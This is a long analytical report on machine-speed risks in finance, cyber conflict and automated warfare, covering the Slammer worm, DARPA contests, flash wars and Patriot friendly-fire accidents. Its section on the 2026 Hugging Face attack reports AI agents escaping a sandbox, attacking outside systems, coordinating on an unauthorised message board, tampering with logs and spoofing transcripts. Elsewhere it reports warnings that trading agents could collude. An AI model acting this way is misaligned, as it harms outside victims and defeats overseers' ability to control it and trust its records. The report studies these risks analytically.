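Trading firms seem much more cautious about letting language models trade on their own. Business Standard reports that firms use them to read news, draft memos and detect fraud, but still want a human in the loop when real money is at stake. Poor results are one reason. The Alpha Arena models together lost about a third of their money, and only 6 of the 32 results were profitable. Professional traders said in November 2026 that the risk of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships would keep them employed for a while (St. Clair,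 2026, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*).

A Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey cited by Banking Exchange found that 52 percent of finance firms already used agentic AI. Many of these uses were in lower-risk areas, so the survey is not evidence that half of all firms let agents trade.

Small investors have adopted AI agents faster. Robinhood, a US broker popular with them, reported more than 150,000 accounts for AI agents by September 2026, according to Wang and Saxena. That is far more than the 400 agents in their simulation, but many of these accounts are probably small, and they are unlikely to all hold the same share. The risk would be greatest in a thinly traded share that became popular with many agents at once.

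The Bank of England has expressed growing concern about AI in markets. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, a member of its Financial Policy Committee, told members of parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI at the time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By April 2026 the Bank was testing whether AI agents might herd and deepen a sell-off (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). In November, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported Hall's warning that trading agents could collude, increase volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity. The Bank has not reported that AI agents have caused a crash.

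### What simulated markets leave out

A simulation lets researchers change one thing at a time and repeat a crash as often as they like. It can show that a mechanism is possible, but not how often it will occur in a real market, where owners switch off agents that lose money and bargain hunters buy when prices fall. Real agents also differ in size and purpose, whereas Dou and colleagues gave all their speculators the same algorithm and settings. They say this uniformity helps collusion but is not essential to it. In an earlier version of the paper, they call the work a qualitative proof of concept.

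The results can also depend on how the agents are trained. Anand and colleagues' agents withdrew so readily partly because they experimented less and less during training. Agents that kept trying both options would have learned more accurately what staying was worth. The researchers consider endless experimentation unrealistic because it costs money, but a firm that regularly retrains its agents might come closer to that.

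Aldridge and Krawciw simulated two agents using synthetic data and found that crowding raised the risk of large joint losses from 39.2 to 79.3 percent. These figures reflect their assumptions rather than the behaviour of any actual pair of funds. They also mention a real case from August 2007, when one or more large funds had to sell shares quickly and caused losses at unconnected funds with similar portfolios. Those funds used strategies designed by people, and the losses spread over several days, so similar behaviour can do serious damage without learning agents or extreme speed.

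The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, is building a more realistic test with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The test, *Project Logos* (2026), is designed to compare language-model agents with rule-based ones as portfolio managers. The researchers plan to study what makes the agents' decisions correlated, whether stress amplifies the effect, and what might reduce it. In June 2026, BIS listed the project as ongoing and had not posted any results.

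Even a good simulation would need to start from the real market's mix of agents, which regulators do not know. Anand and colleagues recommend that firms report which types of AI they use and how they train them. Regulators would also need to know what the agents hold, because agents that use the same model but own different stocks may never sell the same thing at the same time.

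## Automated attack and defence in computer networks

No one can halt all activity on the internet the way a stock exchange can halt all its trading. When an attack spreads from one computer to another, each owner has to stop it on their own network.

In January 2003 a worm called Slammer, or Sapphire, gave people almost no time to respond. A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without anyone's help. Slammer appeared shortly before 05:30 UTC on a Saturday, about half past midnight in New York, and attacked machines running certain Microsoft database software. In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) reconstructed its growth from traffic reaching networks they monitored. In the first minute the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds. Within ten minutes the worm had reached more than 90 percent of the vulnerable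 machines, and it infected at least 75,000 in all.

Growing from one machine to 75,000 takes 16.2 doublings, or two minutes and 18 seconds at 8.5 seconds each. The actual spread took longer, because after about three minutes the worm's copies were sending so much traffic that they slowed each other down. An earlier worm, Code Red, doubled every 37 minutes, so the same growth would have taken ten hours.

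Many network operators began blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour, which is quick for the middle of a weekend night, but by then the worm had infected almost every machine it could. Code Red's infections would have doubled fewer than two times in that hour. Slammer spread faster mainly because it sent one small message to each address and moved on, while Code Red waited for an answer. Because no attempt depended on the one before, every infected machine could try new addresses at the same time.

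The worm carried no destructive instructions, but its traffic alone led to cancelled flights, put cash machines out of service and disabled data-entry terminals at an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington. The operators' blocks came too late to prevent infections, but they did relieve the congestion. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003), a longer study by the same researchers, concludes that defences against such worms have to work automatically. It adds that Slammer was unusually easy to block because it used a channel that few important services needed. If it had used the same channel as ordinary web pages, blocking it might have done more harm than the worm did.

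People did have time to prevent the infections. Microsoft had released a repair for the flaw by July 2002, which gave owners about six months to install it. Once Slammer began to spread, they had ten minutes to react, which was too short. Slammer also had no rival, since it was a single program following a fixed rule and none of the systems it reached acted against it.

### Contests between machines

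In 2016, the US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, in which seven machines competed against one another with no human help. Each machine received the same unfamiliar programs, looked for flaws in them, repaired its own copies and tried to show that it could break into its rivals' copies. A machine lost points if its repairs broke a program or slowed it down, so repairing everything as fast as possible was not necessarily the best strategy.

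The winner, Mayhem, then entered a tournament against teams of human hackers and finished last. People had written the programs for the contest, which ran in a simplified computing environment, and had set the scoring rules. The final therefore showed that machines could attack and defend on their own in a contest that the organisers could stop at any time and that could not damage outside systems.

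DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which held its final in 2025, used real open-source software. The organisers planted flaws in it, and the teams' systems, which now included language models, had to find and repair them without human help. The systems found most of the planted flaws and repaired most of those they found. They also found some genuine ones. Unlike in 2016, the systems did not attack one another, so the contest tested automated repair but not direct competition.

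Outside the contest, a repair still needs several human decisions. The software's maintainers have to accept it, and every user has to install it.

### Attacks and repairs

Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) concludes that attackers routinely exploit software flaws before a patch exists. Google's security researchers measure the time from a patch's release to the first known attack on the flaw. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, the average fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus one day in 2024 and an estimated minus seven days in 2025, meaning that the first known attack came an average of seven days before the patch.

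A few very early attacks can pull the average below zero even when most attacks come after the repair. If attackers used nine flaws three days after the repair and a tenth flaw 97 days before it, the average would be minus seven days, although owners would have had three days to act on nine of the ten flaws. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, counted 90 zero-days (flaws that attackers use before a repair exists) in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023, and describe the number as stabilising. The falling average is therefore poor evidence that attackers are finding many more secret flaws.

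Unlike Google's average, the average from the Zero Day Clock, the tracker behind The Cipher Brief's argument for removing human approval, was still above zero in 2026. The two cannot be compared directly, because the Zero Day Clock counts from the announcement of a flaw and Google counts from the repair. Google's figures also provide little evidence about the newest AI models, because *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026), from Mandiant, the Google subsidiary that investigates break-ins, draws on cases from 2025.

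Organisations install repairs much more slowly than this. CPO Magazine summarises the telecoms company Verizon's 2026 annual report on data breaches, which examined flaws that a US government agency lists as already in use by attackers. The median time to repair one rose from 32 days to 43, and organisations repaired only 26 percent of them. The median presumably covers only the flaws that were repaired, since most were not. The report also found that 31 percent of breaches between October 2024 and November 2025 began with an exploited flaw. IT Brew's *By the numbers* notes that this put flaws ahead of stolen passwords for the first time.

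*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) repeats Verizon's image of defenders on a treadmill that is speeding up. Abbasi works for Qualys, which supplied Verizon with more than a billion repair records. Organisations that don't use a company like Qualys may well be slower to make repairs.

A person who takes ten minutes to approve a repair adds about 0.02 percent to a 43-day delay. Most of the delay comes from the workload, because the number of serious flaws needing repair rose by half in a year. Verizon's researchers write that there are often "too many vulnerabilities and not enough time for patching all of them".

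Even instant installation would not help against a flaw that attackers have been using for a week. The defender then has to notice the intruder, which also takes days. SecurityWeek reports that intruders in Mandiant's cases went unnoticed for a median of 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before but down from 146 in 2015. Mandiant attributes the recent rise to spies and insiders who want to stay hidden as long as possible. In 34 percent of cases, the victim learned of the intrusion from an outsider. The 22 seconds in Help Net Security's headline is the time some intruders take to pass their access to another group. An attack can include steps too fast for any person to respond to and still last for weeks, which gives a defender many chances to interrupt it.

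### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability internally, with reduced safeguards. The agents escaped an environment meant to keep them off the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems as well as Hugging Face's. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model.

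| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | The behaviour that led to the attack appears in OpenAI's research environment |
| 7 July | Start of the period that outside investigators later examined |
| 11–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were the likely source |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes this public |

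OpenAI identified its agents nine days after the attack began, a week after it ended and four days after Hugging Face, the victim, had announced it. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some login credentials and learned that it had already done so. Hugging Face was quicker than most victims, disclosing the attack three days after it ended, while the median intruder in Mandiant's cases stayed hidden for two weeks.

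At OpenAI's request, two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at the company. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes about 1,200 agents that should have been in separate environments but coordinated through an unauthorised shared message board. According to noze's summary, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

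Spread evenly over the seven days from 7 to 13 July, 70,000 messages come to about seven a minute, or eight a day from each agent. Four people working eight hours a day that week could have read them all at ten seconds a message. There were presumably bursts that would have overwhelmed them, and understanding a message is harder than reading it. Still, the average pace was not machine speed, and a person who sampled one message in a hundred would have seen about 100 a day.

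According to CyberScoop, OpenAI found that the behaviour emerged more than two months before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. If the first of these counts as the first detectable sign, OpenAI also had much longer than a week to respond.

The agents' own behaviour made the records harder to trust. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a short account that the agents tried to trick the program that scored their test, including by trying to tamper with logs. According to noze's summary, 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. An overseer who relied on such records might have seen nothing wrong even when checking at the right moment.

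All these agents belonged to one developer and were cooperating with each other, so the case provides no evidence about rivalry. It is good evidence of late detection, but OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026). Evidence of what the company knew before and after that week comes mostly from the company itself.

### Striking back automatically

A feedback loop between states would require at least two of them to have systems that answer an attack with an attack. In August 2014, Wired magazine reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had been planning such a system. The report drew on leaked documents and interviews with Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program* describes a program called MonsterMind, which would scan internet traffic for the beginnings of a foreign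 attack and could counterattack without human involvement. The reports describe a planned system, which is weaker evidence than one in use.

Snowden objected that attackers often route their traffic through innocent countries and can fake its origin. In an example quoted by SecurityWeek, someone in China makes an attack appear to come from Russia, and the United States hits a Russian hospital in response. The Register's *Snowden on NSA's MonsterMind TERROR* (2014) adds that the country wrongly hit then retaliates. A single person could start such an exchange between two states that were not in conflict.

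Whether an exchange of automated attacks grows or dies out depends on how strongly each side retaliates. If two states both program their systems to do as much damage as they have just suffered, one attack leads to an indefinite series of equal strikes. If each system overestimates the damage by 10 percent, every full round of two strikes multiplies the damage per strike by 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21, and after 13 rounds a strike does more than ten times the damage of the first. If each side instead does 80 percent of the damage it suffered, the strikes shrink, and all of them together do five times the damage of the first. When retaliation is meant to be proportionate, a small measurement error therefore determines whether the exchange dies out.

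Misattribution draws new participants into a conflict. A system that retaliates against 1,000 attacks a year and identifies the source correctly 99 percent of the time will hit about ten bystanders a year, some of which may have systems that retaliate automatically too. A hostile third party has a strong incentive to increase the error rate.

Automatic defence is dangerous when the system can act on somebody else's computers. A system that only blocks traffic or disconnects a machine can inconvenience its owner, as it might have when blocking a worm that used the same channel as web traffic, but it gives the other side little to retaliate against.

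Requiring a person to approve a counter-attack would slow the exchange, but that person would have the same difficulty finding the source. Even though OpenAI could examine its own computers, it needed a week after the attack to recognise the agents as its own. The company says the agents had also gained access to other outside systems, so a victim that struck back at the apparent source within seconds might have hit another victim. If the victim had been a government, it could also have mistaken one company's runaway test for an attack by the United States.

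### Speed, effect and control

A counter-attack also has to work, and Lennart Maschmeyer, a security researcher at ETH Zürich, argues that this is harder than most people assume. *The Subversive Trilemma* (Maschmeyer, 2021) compares hacking with older forms of subversion, such as placing a spy in a factory. Both depend on secretly exploiting a system that somebody else designed. The attacker has to find a weakness, get in unnoticed, learn how the system works and keep control of it until it is needed.

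Maschmeyer concludes that an attacker has to trade off speed, intensity and control. Speed is how quickly an operation produces its effect. Intensity is how severe the effect is and how many people it touches. Control is how far the attacker can direct the system and its effects. Hurrying leaves less time to study the target, which leads to mistakes. Aiming for a larger effect means breaking into more systems or more sensitive ones, which raises the risk of detection. Limiting the damage to the intended victims takes extra work and time. An attacker may maximize two of the three at most, and usually loses much of the third by doing so.

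He tests this on five operations against Ukraine that researchers attribute to hackers backed by Russia:

| Target or name | Time taken | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 3 months | Staff restored the computers from backups before the vote |
| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | 230,000 people lost power, for up to six hours |
| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | Part of Kyiv lost power for 75 minutes |
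| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Mass destruction of data, measurable harm to the economy, and damage to unintended victims |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | A small disruption that stayed under control |

In the first of the two attacks on the power grid, the hackers spent five months getting from an employee's e-mail to the physical control systems and another 14 learning how to operate them. The companies had discovered the intrusion months before the power went out but did nothing about it, so the attackers benefited more from luck than from stealth. Workers restored the power by switching to manual control. In the second attack, the hackers had built software that could have caused lasting damage, but most of it had no effect because they got the format of some network addresses wrong.

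Five operations, four of them by the same group against the same country, cannot establish a general law. Maschmeyer chose Ukraine because he expected the constraints to be weakest there, which makes the evidence stronger than the small sample suggests. However, he counts the 2016 attack as more intense than the one before it because of what it could have done, although it did less. In *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer’s “Subversion Trilemma”*, Healey (2022) objected that the conclusion that such operations are of limited use ignored several key factors. Maschmeyer (2022) replied in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* that any operation that relies on secret exploitation faces the trade-off, and that such operations work less well the more urgent and important the goal is.

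If he is right, both sides in a rapid exchange of counter-attacks would soon run out of prepared attacks. A state can do serious damage within minutes only to systems that it has already broken into and studied. Once it attacks, the victim can remove the hostile software and repair the flaw, and preparing another attack takes months. The 13 rounds in the example would take 13 minutes if each side needed 30 seconds per strike, but more than six years if each needed three months. Flooding a network with traffic needs no such preparation, though its effects are mostly temporary.

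This argument is about how long an operation takes to prepare, so a fast-spreading worm does not refute it. Slammer spread in ten minutes, but its author may have spent weeks preparing it. NotPetya also spread by itself, but only after six months of work.

Maschmeyer's argument is most vulnerable on preparation time, which AI agents could shorten. If agents had sped up only the hackers' study of the Ukrainian power controls in the 2015 operation, making it ten times faster, that stage would have taken six weeks instead of 14 months, and the whole operation 6.4 months instead of 19. If the break-in had also gone ten times faster, the total would have been under two months. A state could then have several attacks ready at once and replace one soon after using it. But more computing power does not shorten the time spent waiting for an employee to open an e-mail or for the target to show how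 it normally runs.

The attack on Hugging Face is the best public evidence that the work has already become faster. Agents compromised the company's systems within days, without months of preparation for that target. The attack also fits the trade-off fairly well, because OpenAI did not control the operation or know about it, and the victim noticed quickly. A software company that operates online is a much easier target for software agents than a power station, where someone can throw a switch by hand. The case therefore weakens the claim that serious operations must be slow, but leaves the claim about control mostly intact.

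Defenders can use the same tools, as the AI Cyber Challenge showed, and attackers cannot stockpile flaws that defenders repair first. Which side gains more will probably depend on whether organisations can install repairs faster than they do now. An attacker needs only one unrepaired machine, and the owners in Verizon's data left three quarters of the listed flaws open.

Maschmeyer's conclusion is reassuring about governments that want a precise political result, because they have good reason to avoid attacks they cannot control, but it is less reassuring about accidents. Of the five operations, only NotPetya measurably affected the balance of power, and it was also the one its makers could not contain. A government in a hurry might accept that loss of control, and agents trying to improve a test score have no political goal that would give them a reason to avoid it.

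## Escalation between automated military systems

A serious hacking operation can take months to prepare, but an army's weapons are ready to fire as soon as it deploys them. If two hostile forces both let software decide when to fire, they could destroy many of each other's weapons in a flash war before either commander knew anything had happened.

### How a flash war would start

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) describes a severe political crisis in which each side thinks war may break out. Both sides have moved swarms close to each other, each a group of drones that coordinate their own movements. A remote operator faces a communication delay of up to a few seconds and may need a few minutes to think, by which time the swarm could be gone. Each side therefore lets software decide how its swarm responds.

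One swarm's sensors then detect what looks like an attack. The cause might be sunlight that the software misidentifies as a rocket's flame, an unexpected move by the other swarm, or a malfunction. The software has a split second to evade or fire, and its designers may have programmed it to fire because drones that wait might be destroyed first. The other swarm now detects a real attack and fires back. Every alarm after the first false one is accurate, so better sensors would not stop the exchange once it had begun. By the time the commanders find out, each can see that the other side has fired on their forces.

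Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, explains in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) why neither side would be likely to discover this problem in testing. Competitors don't share their algorithms, so nobody can run the two systems together before they meet in a crisis. A force could make its system's behaviour easy to predict, which would help a cautious rival avoid provoking it, but a hostile rival could use the same knowledge to manipulate it. Scharre also notes that war has no equivalent of the regulators who can halt a stock market. He used the term "flash war" for this danger in a 2018 article for *Foreign Policy*.

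Michael Horowitz, who proposed the thought experiment about the Cuban blockade, warned that fighting at machine speed can help a country win sooner but can also make it lose sooner, according to NTI's *Risky Business*. A government that expects the first hours to decide a war has a reason to attack first, or to give its weapons more freedom before the fighting starts, even without a false alarm or a misreading of the other side's intentions. The University of Oxford's *When Speed Kills* outlines Horowitz's 2019 talk, which covered arms races and crises as well as escalation during a war.

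The ammunition within range limits how far the first exchange can go. Suppose each side has 100 drones that destroy themselves when they attack, and each drone launched causes the other side's software to launch two half a second later. The volleys grow from 1 to 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. The eighth would need 128 drones, but the side launching it has only 58 left. Three and a half seconds after the first launch, that side has launched all its drones and the other has 15 left.

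A commander could not have stopped this exchange, but it ended without intervention. It spreads only if software at other bases, or software controlling longer-range weapons, is programmed to respond to the losses. Altmann and Sauer add that the mechanism requires such weapons on both sides.

In an October 2025 interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre discussed a more lasting loss of control, the "battlefield singularity", which Rodriguez also called "hyperwar". Combat becomes too fast for people to respond to, so armies have to take them out of the loop altogether. Warships have had automatic modes for shooting down incoming missiles since at least the 1980s, though crews have seldom used them in combat. Scharre imagines this narrow use of automation expanding until thousands of drones fight along a whole front. Commanders would watch like coaches beside a pitch, able to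 change the general instructions but not to intervene in real time.

In a hyperwar, people would be unable to follow the fighting even when everything worked as intended. Scharre expects this kind of war to take decades to develop, and he asks how anyone would end it. A flash war could happen much sooner, since it needs only two automated forces in one place, but it would be an accident from which people might recover.

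### The Patriot batteries

Accidents with automated air defences are the best evidence of how such weapons fail. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries, which fire at aircraft and missiles from the ground, shot down two friendly aircraft and killed their crews.

In late March, a battery's software misidentified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar. The electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft also failed, as it had in many exercises. The battery could not fire without human approval, but its operator accepted the classification and approved the shot. Scharre gives this as an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking.

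The Army then kept its batteries on standby to prevent automatic firing. On 2 April, one of them reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator switched the battery to "ready" to prepare, without realising or remembering that it was in automatic mode and would fire as soon as it was ready. Its missile hit a nearby US Navy F/A-18, and investigators could not establish why.

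These were two of the 11 shots Patriots took during the invasion, or 18 percent. But there were 60 batteries, and coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights. If every battery had tracked every flight, together they would have had about 2.5 million chances to make such a mistake, and the error rate would be less than one in a million. No battery could have tracked every flight, so the true rate was higher.

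Even the lower rate would be worrying on a tense border. If one side had 1,000 automated systems there, and each tracked 100 of the other side's aircraft or drones a day, the systems would mistakenly attack about once every 12 days. The Patriot's designers and trainers have corrected the faults behind the 2003 accidents, but new systems will have other faults.

A less well-known incident comes closer to a flash war. The day after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16, whose pilot fired on the radar and destroyed it, killing no one. A machine had treated an aircraft as a target and the pilot had responded with force, which is how the exchange between two swarms begins. It went no further, presumably because both belonged to the same side and could find out what had happened, whereas a hostile army might have fired back.

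However, a person was flying the F-16, and neither fatal accident involved an automated system on the other side. The Patriot incidents therefore show that automated weapons can mistake a friend for an attacker, but not that two such weapons would keep triggering each other. Scharre argues that human operators prevented a much worse outcome by stopping the batteries after each mistake, whereas a fully autonomous battery might have kept firing until it ran out of missiles. That seems likely for the fault behind the loss of the Tornado, which could have recurred, but less likely for the strange sequence of events behind the loss of the F/A-18.

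In July 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes, a warship with the automated Aegis defence system, mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. According to an article in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, the crew fired despite conflicting data, and the US government called it an accident while Iran's leaders called it deliberate. Governments can evidently mistake an error for an attack even when they have plenty of time to investigate, so more time would not always prevent retaliation.

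### Human players

Yuna Wong and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, ran a war game to find out whether decisions at machine speed could make a crisis escalate at machine speed. *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), a RAND interview with Wong, describes a scenario in which China was the dominant regional power and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. All of them had AI and autonomous systems.

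The speed of those systems led to escalation the players had not intended. The researchers had wondered whether robots might simply destroy each other without anyone caring, but the fighting later killed people, and Wong says it was "a different game after that".

The players also changed how autonomous their systems were to signal resolve, much as a government might put its forces on alert. This makes a crisis more dangerous even when sensors work properly, because the settings that show resolve also remove the time people have to reconsider. RAND's summary adds that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding an opponent's signals, especially signals that it wants to de-escalate.

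RAND calls the study exploratory and recommends playing more scenarios. The weapons in such a game do only what its designers and players imagine, so the game can reveal a danger that planners had overlooked but cannot measure how likely that danger is. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, also warn that war games make players much more inclined to act than real leaders are. Holding back makes a game dull for its players, even though a president who holds back may avoid a war.

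Other war games, by contrast, suggest that replacing pilots with machines might make a clash less likely to escalate. According to The Forge, Erik Lin-Greenberg used war games and surveys to show that military officers retaliate less aggressively for the loss of a drone than for the loss of a crewed aircraft.

Losing a drone is easier to accept than losing a pilot, but the article in The Forge argues that this also leads commanders to take more risks with drones. In February 2018, an armed Iranian drone entered Israel from Syria. Israel shot it down and bombed the base it had come from. Syrian missiles then brought down an Israeli F-16, and Israel responded by striking Syrian air defences and military positions near Damascus. Russian intervention eventually ended the exchange. Iran would probably not have sent a pilot on that flight, so using a drone may have helped to start the exchange,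 even if it made the loss easier to accept.

People decided to retaliate in that case, and people can also change their minds. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in 2019, President Trump ordered a retaliatory strike, then cancelled it less than an hour before it was due and approved cyber-attacks instead. Lin-Greenberg's result depends on people making this kind of choice. Software that answers every attack with another attack will treat the loss of a drone as seriously as the loss of a pilot unless somebody has programmed it not to.

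### Language models as players

Researchers have also had language models play the leaders in simulated crises. League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, had expected their models to escalate. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had reported escalation in an earlier study, and Kenneth Payne had found that the models used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 percent of his simulations.

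Their own game was about two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. They played it in three versions:

| Version | What happened |
|---|---|
| Each side sets its own goals | No war, though there were nuclear demonstrations |
| Red also gets new tactical nuclear weapons | No war and no demonstrations |
| Red has orders to settle the dispute on its own terms | Nuclear war |

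League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, too few to explain the difference but enough to cast doubt on the idea that language models nearly always use nuclear weapons. If models used them in 95 percent of runs under any rules, three runs in a row without nuclear use would happen about once in 8,000 attempts.

They suggest that the goals in a game, rather than the models' own tendencies, cause the escalation. Other researchers blame the models' training data, which contain far more about threats and nuclear strategy than about calming a crisis. Payne's game differed from theirs in at least two ways, since he specified goals and had the models choose from a menu of moves instead of writing their own. Nobody yet knows which of these differences mattered. League and Dawson propose running one model through one scenario a few hundred times, changing one feature at a time.

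If the explanation about goals is right, the result is not very reassuring. An army would normally give an automated system an objective, so the version that ended in nuclear war may be the most realistic of the three in this respect. But an order to settle a border dispute is far broader than an order to protect a ship, and a narrower objective gives a system less reason to widen the war.

Running the same model thousands of times gives a precise figure for that model in that game, but any bias in the model will be present in every run. The models may also repeat history instead of reasoning. In a set of games about the Napoleonic Wars, League and Dawson found that France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. No two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war, so there is also no record to check the models' decisions against.

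None of these simulations tests machine speed, because the models take turns and neither side can act again before the other has had a chance to respond. The simulations are more informative about AI that advises leaders than about software that controls weapons.

### Where decision time is the limit

Removing a person makes a military action much faster only if the person's decision takes up a large part of the total time. A missile or an ammunition truck travels at the same speed whether a person or software gave the order. The same is true for a firm that removes a 10-minute review, except that an army usually has less control over how long the other steps take.

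| Action | Physical delay | Does a human decision slow it much? |
|---|---|---|
| Short-range air defence | Tens of seconds before impact | Yes, especially against several missiles |
| Swarms 300 metres apart | About 10 seconds of flight | Yes |
| Swarms 30 kilometres apart | About 17 minutes of flight | Usually not |
| Laser weapons | No flight time, but seconds on each target | Yes, if a person approves every shot |
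| Nuclear launch | 10 to 30 minutes of missile flight | Only if waiting could cost the country its own weapons |
| Moving an army | Days or weeks | No |

The table's drone figures assume a speed of 30 metres a second. In the table, the pressure to automate is strongest in short-range air defence. A missile flying at 300 metres a second, detected 15 kilometres away, arrives in 50 seconds. If the interceptor needs 20 seconds to reach it, the crew has 30 seconds to decide. An officer who needs ten seconds per target can deal with at most three missiles in that time.

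Directed-energy weapons such as lasers reach their targets almost instantly, since light covers ten kilometres in about 33 millionths of a second, but a laser has to stay on a target long enough to damage it. If that takes three seconds, the weapon can destroy 20 drones a minute by itself, but only seven or eight if a person spends five seconds approving each one. If the person instead approves an attack on the whole group once, the weapon needs 65 seconds for all 20. Much of the delay from human approval in this example comes from repeating it for every drone.

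The urgency of a nuclear launch decision differs between countries. Cutting the decision from ten minutes to ten seconds does not make a government's missiles fly any faster. The government gains something important only if an attack would destroy those missiles before it could launch them. A country with a secure second strike, meaning forces such as submarines that can retaliate after an attack, can wait.

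*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* similarly concludes that AI's effect on nuclear stability will depend fundamentally on these forces. According to NTI, Horowitz expects that the leaders most likely to automate their weapons are those who doubt the weapons would survive. Altmann and Sauer warn that swarms could create such doubts by threatening missile submarines, antennas and command systems. Even if such an attack were unlikely to succeed, fear of one could leave leaders with less time than they thought they had.

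Senior officers have applied a rough version of this test. In August 2016 General Paul Selva, then the second most senior officer in the US military, singled out space and cyberspace as places "where speed is of the essence" (quoted in Scharre 2018). In the interview with Rodriguez, Scharre also expects AI to spread fastest in cyberwarfare, because supplies and transport slow down physical war. But even a cyberattack can take months to prepare, as the Ukrainian power-grid operations did.

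CNA's *AI and Autonomy in War* argued in 2018 that common fears about autonomous weapons ignore that armies use them as one part of a longer process for deciding on an attack. It therefore judged the risk of civilian deaths and friendly fire from the feared causes to be low. That judgement did not cover escalation between two automated forces, and it is weaker where armies have since shortened the process.

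Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay argued in 2022 that AI makes human judgement in war more important. Software may predict where an enemy ship will be in an hour, but somebody still has to decide whether sinking it is worth a wider war. Better predictions let an army act on more such decisions. The argument is strong for planning and strategy, where people have hours or days. It applies much less to an officer with 30 seconds to decide, whose judgement may be valuable but come too late.

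In 2016 Scharre drew a parallel with chess, where teams of people and programs played better than either alone. But when a player had only 30 to 60 seconds to make a move, he wrote, the person added nothing and might do harm. He expected that limit to rise as programs improved, until people no longer helped however long they had. If the same happens in war, an action that fails the test today could still lose its human decision-maker later because the software has become more accurate.

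For now, the test limits the flash-war argument to far fewer cases. Two swarms could destroy each other in seconds, but sending new ones might take hours, and moving an army takes weeks. Leaders would have time to decide how to respond, although they would be angry, poorly informed and under pressure. The most dangerous case is a fast clash that seems to threaten a country's nuclear forces, because its leaders might believe they had only minutes to decide.

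### Petrov's five missiles

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was monitoring an automated warning system when it reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles at the Soviet Union. His instructions were to report an attack to his superiors. He thought that an American first strike with only five missiles made no sense and that the new computer system was probably wrong, so he reported a malfunction. The satellite system had in fact registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches.

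Invented numbers can illustrate his reasoning. Suppose the chance of an American attack on any given day is 1 in 10,000, and the system gives a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000 but never misses a real attack. False alarms are then ten times as common as real attacks, so the probability that an alarm is real is only about 9 percent. Suppose also that half of all false alarms would show five missiles or fewer, but only 1 percent of real first strikes would. A report of five missiles then lowers the probability to about 0.2 percent.

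Petrov's important contribution was the last step, which relied on knowledge of how nuclear wars might start rather than on satellite data. Somebody could have programmed the system with the same rule, but only after thinking of it. Scharre says an autonomous system in Petrov's place would have done whatever its programmers had told it to do.

Modern AI may be more flexible than this, but there are no records of real nuclear surprise attacks to train or test it on. Another Soviet system, VRYAN, was supposed to estimate the likelihood of an American attack from signs such as the stockpiling of blood. According to Scharre, its data was worthless because the KGB rewarded agents for sending in reports. An AI system could make a similar mistake, and people might have no way to detect it before a real crisis.

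Automation can also give leaders more time in a crisis. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) accept that machine speed and automation bias could increase the risk of unintended escalation, but they expect some uses of automation to provide this extra time and make nuclear operations more reliable. Software that checks several kinds of sensor at once, for instance, might have given Petrov better grounds for his doubts.

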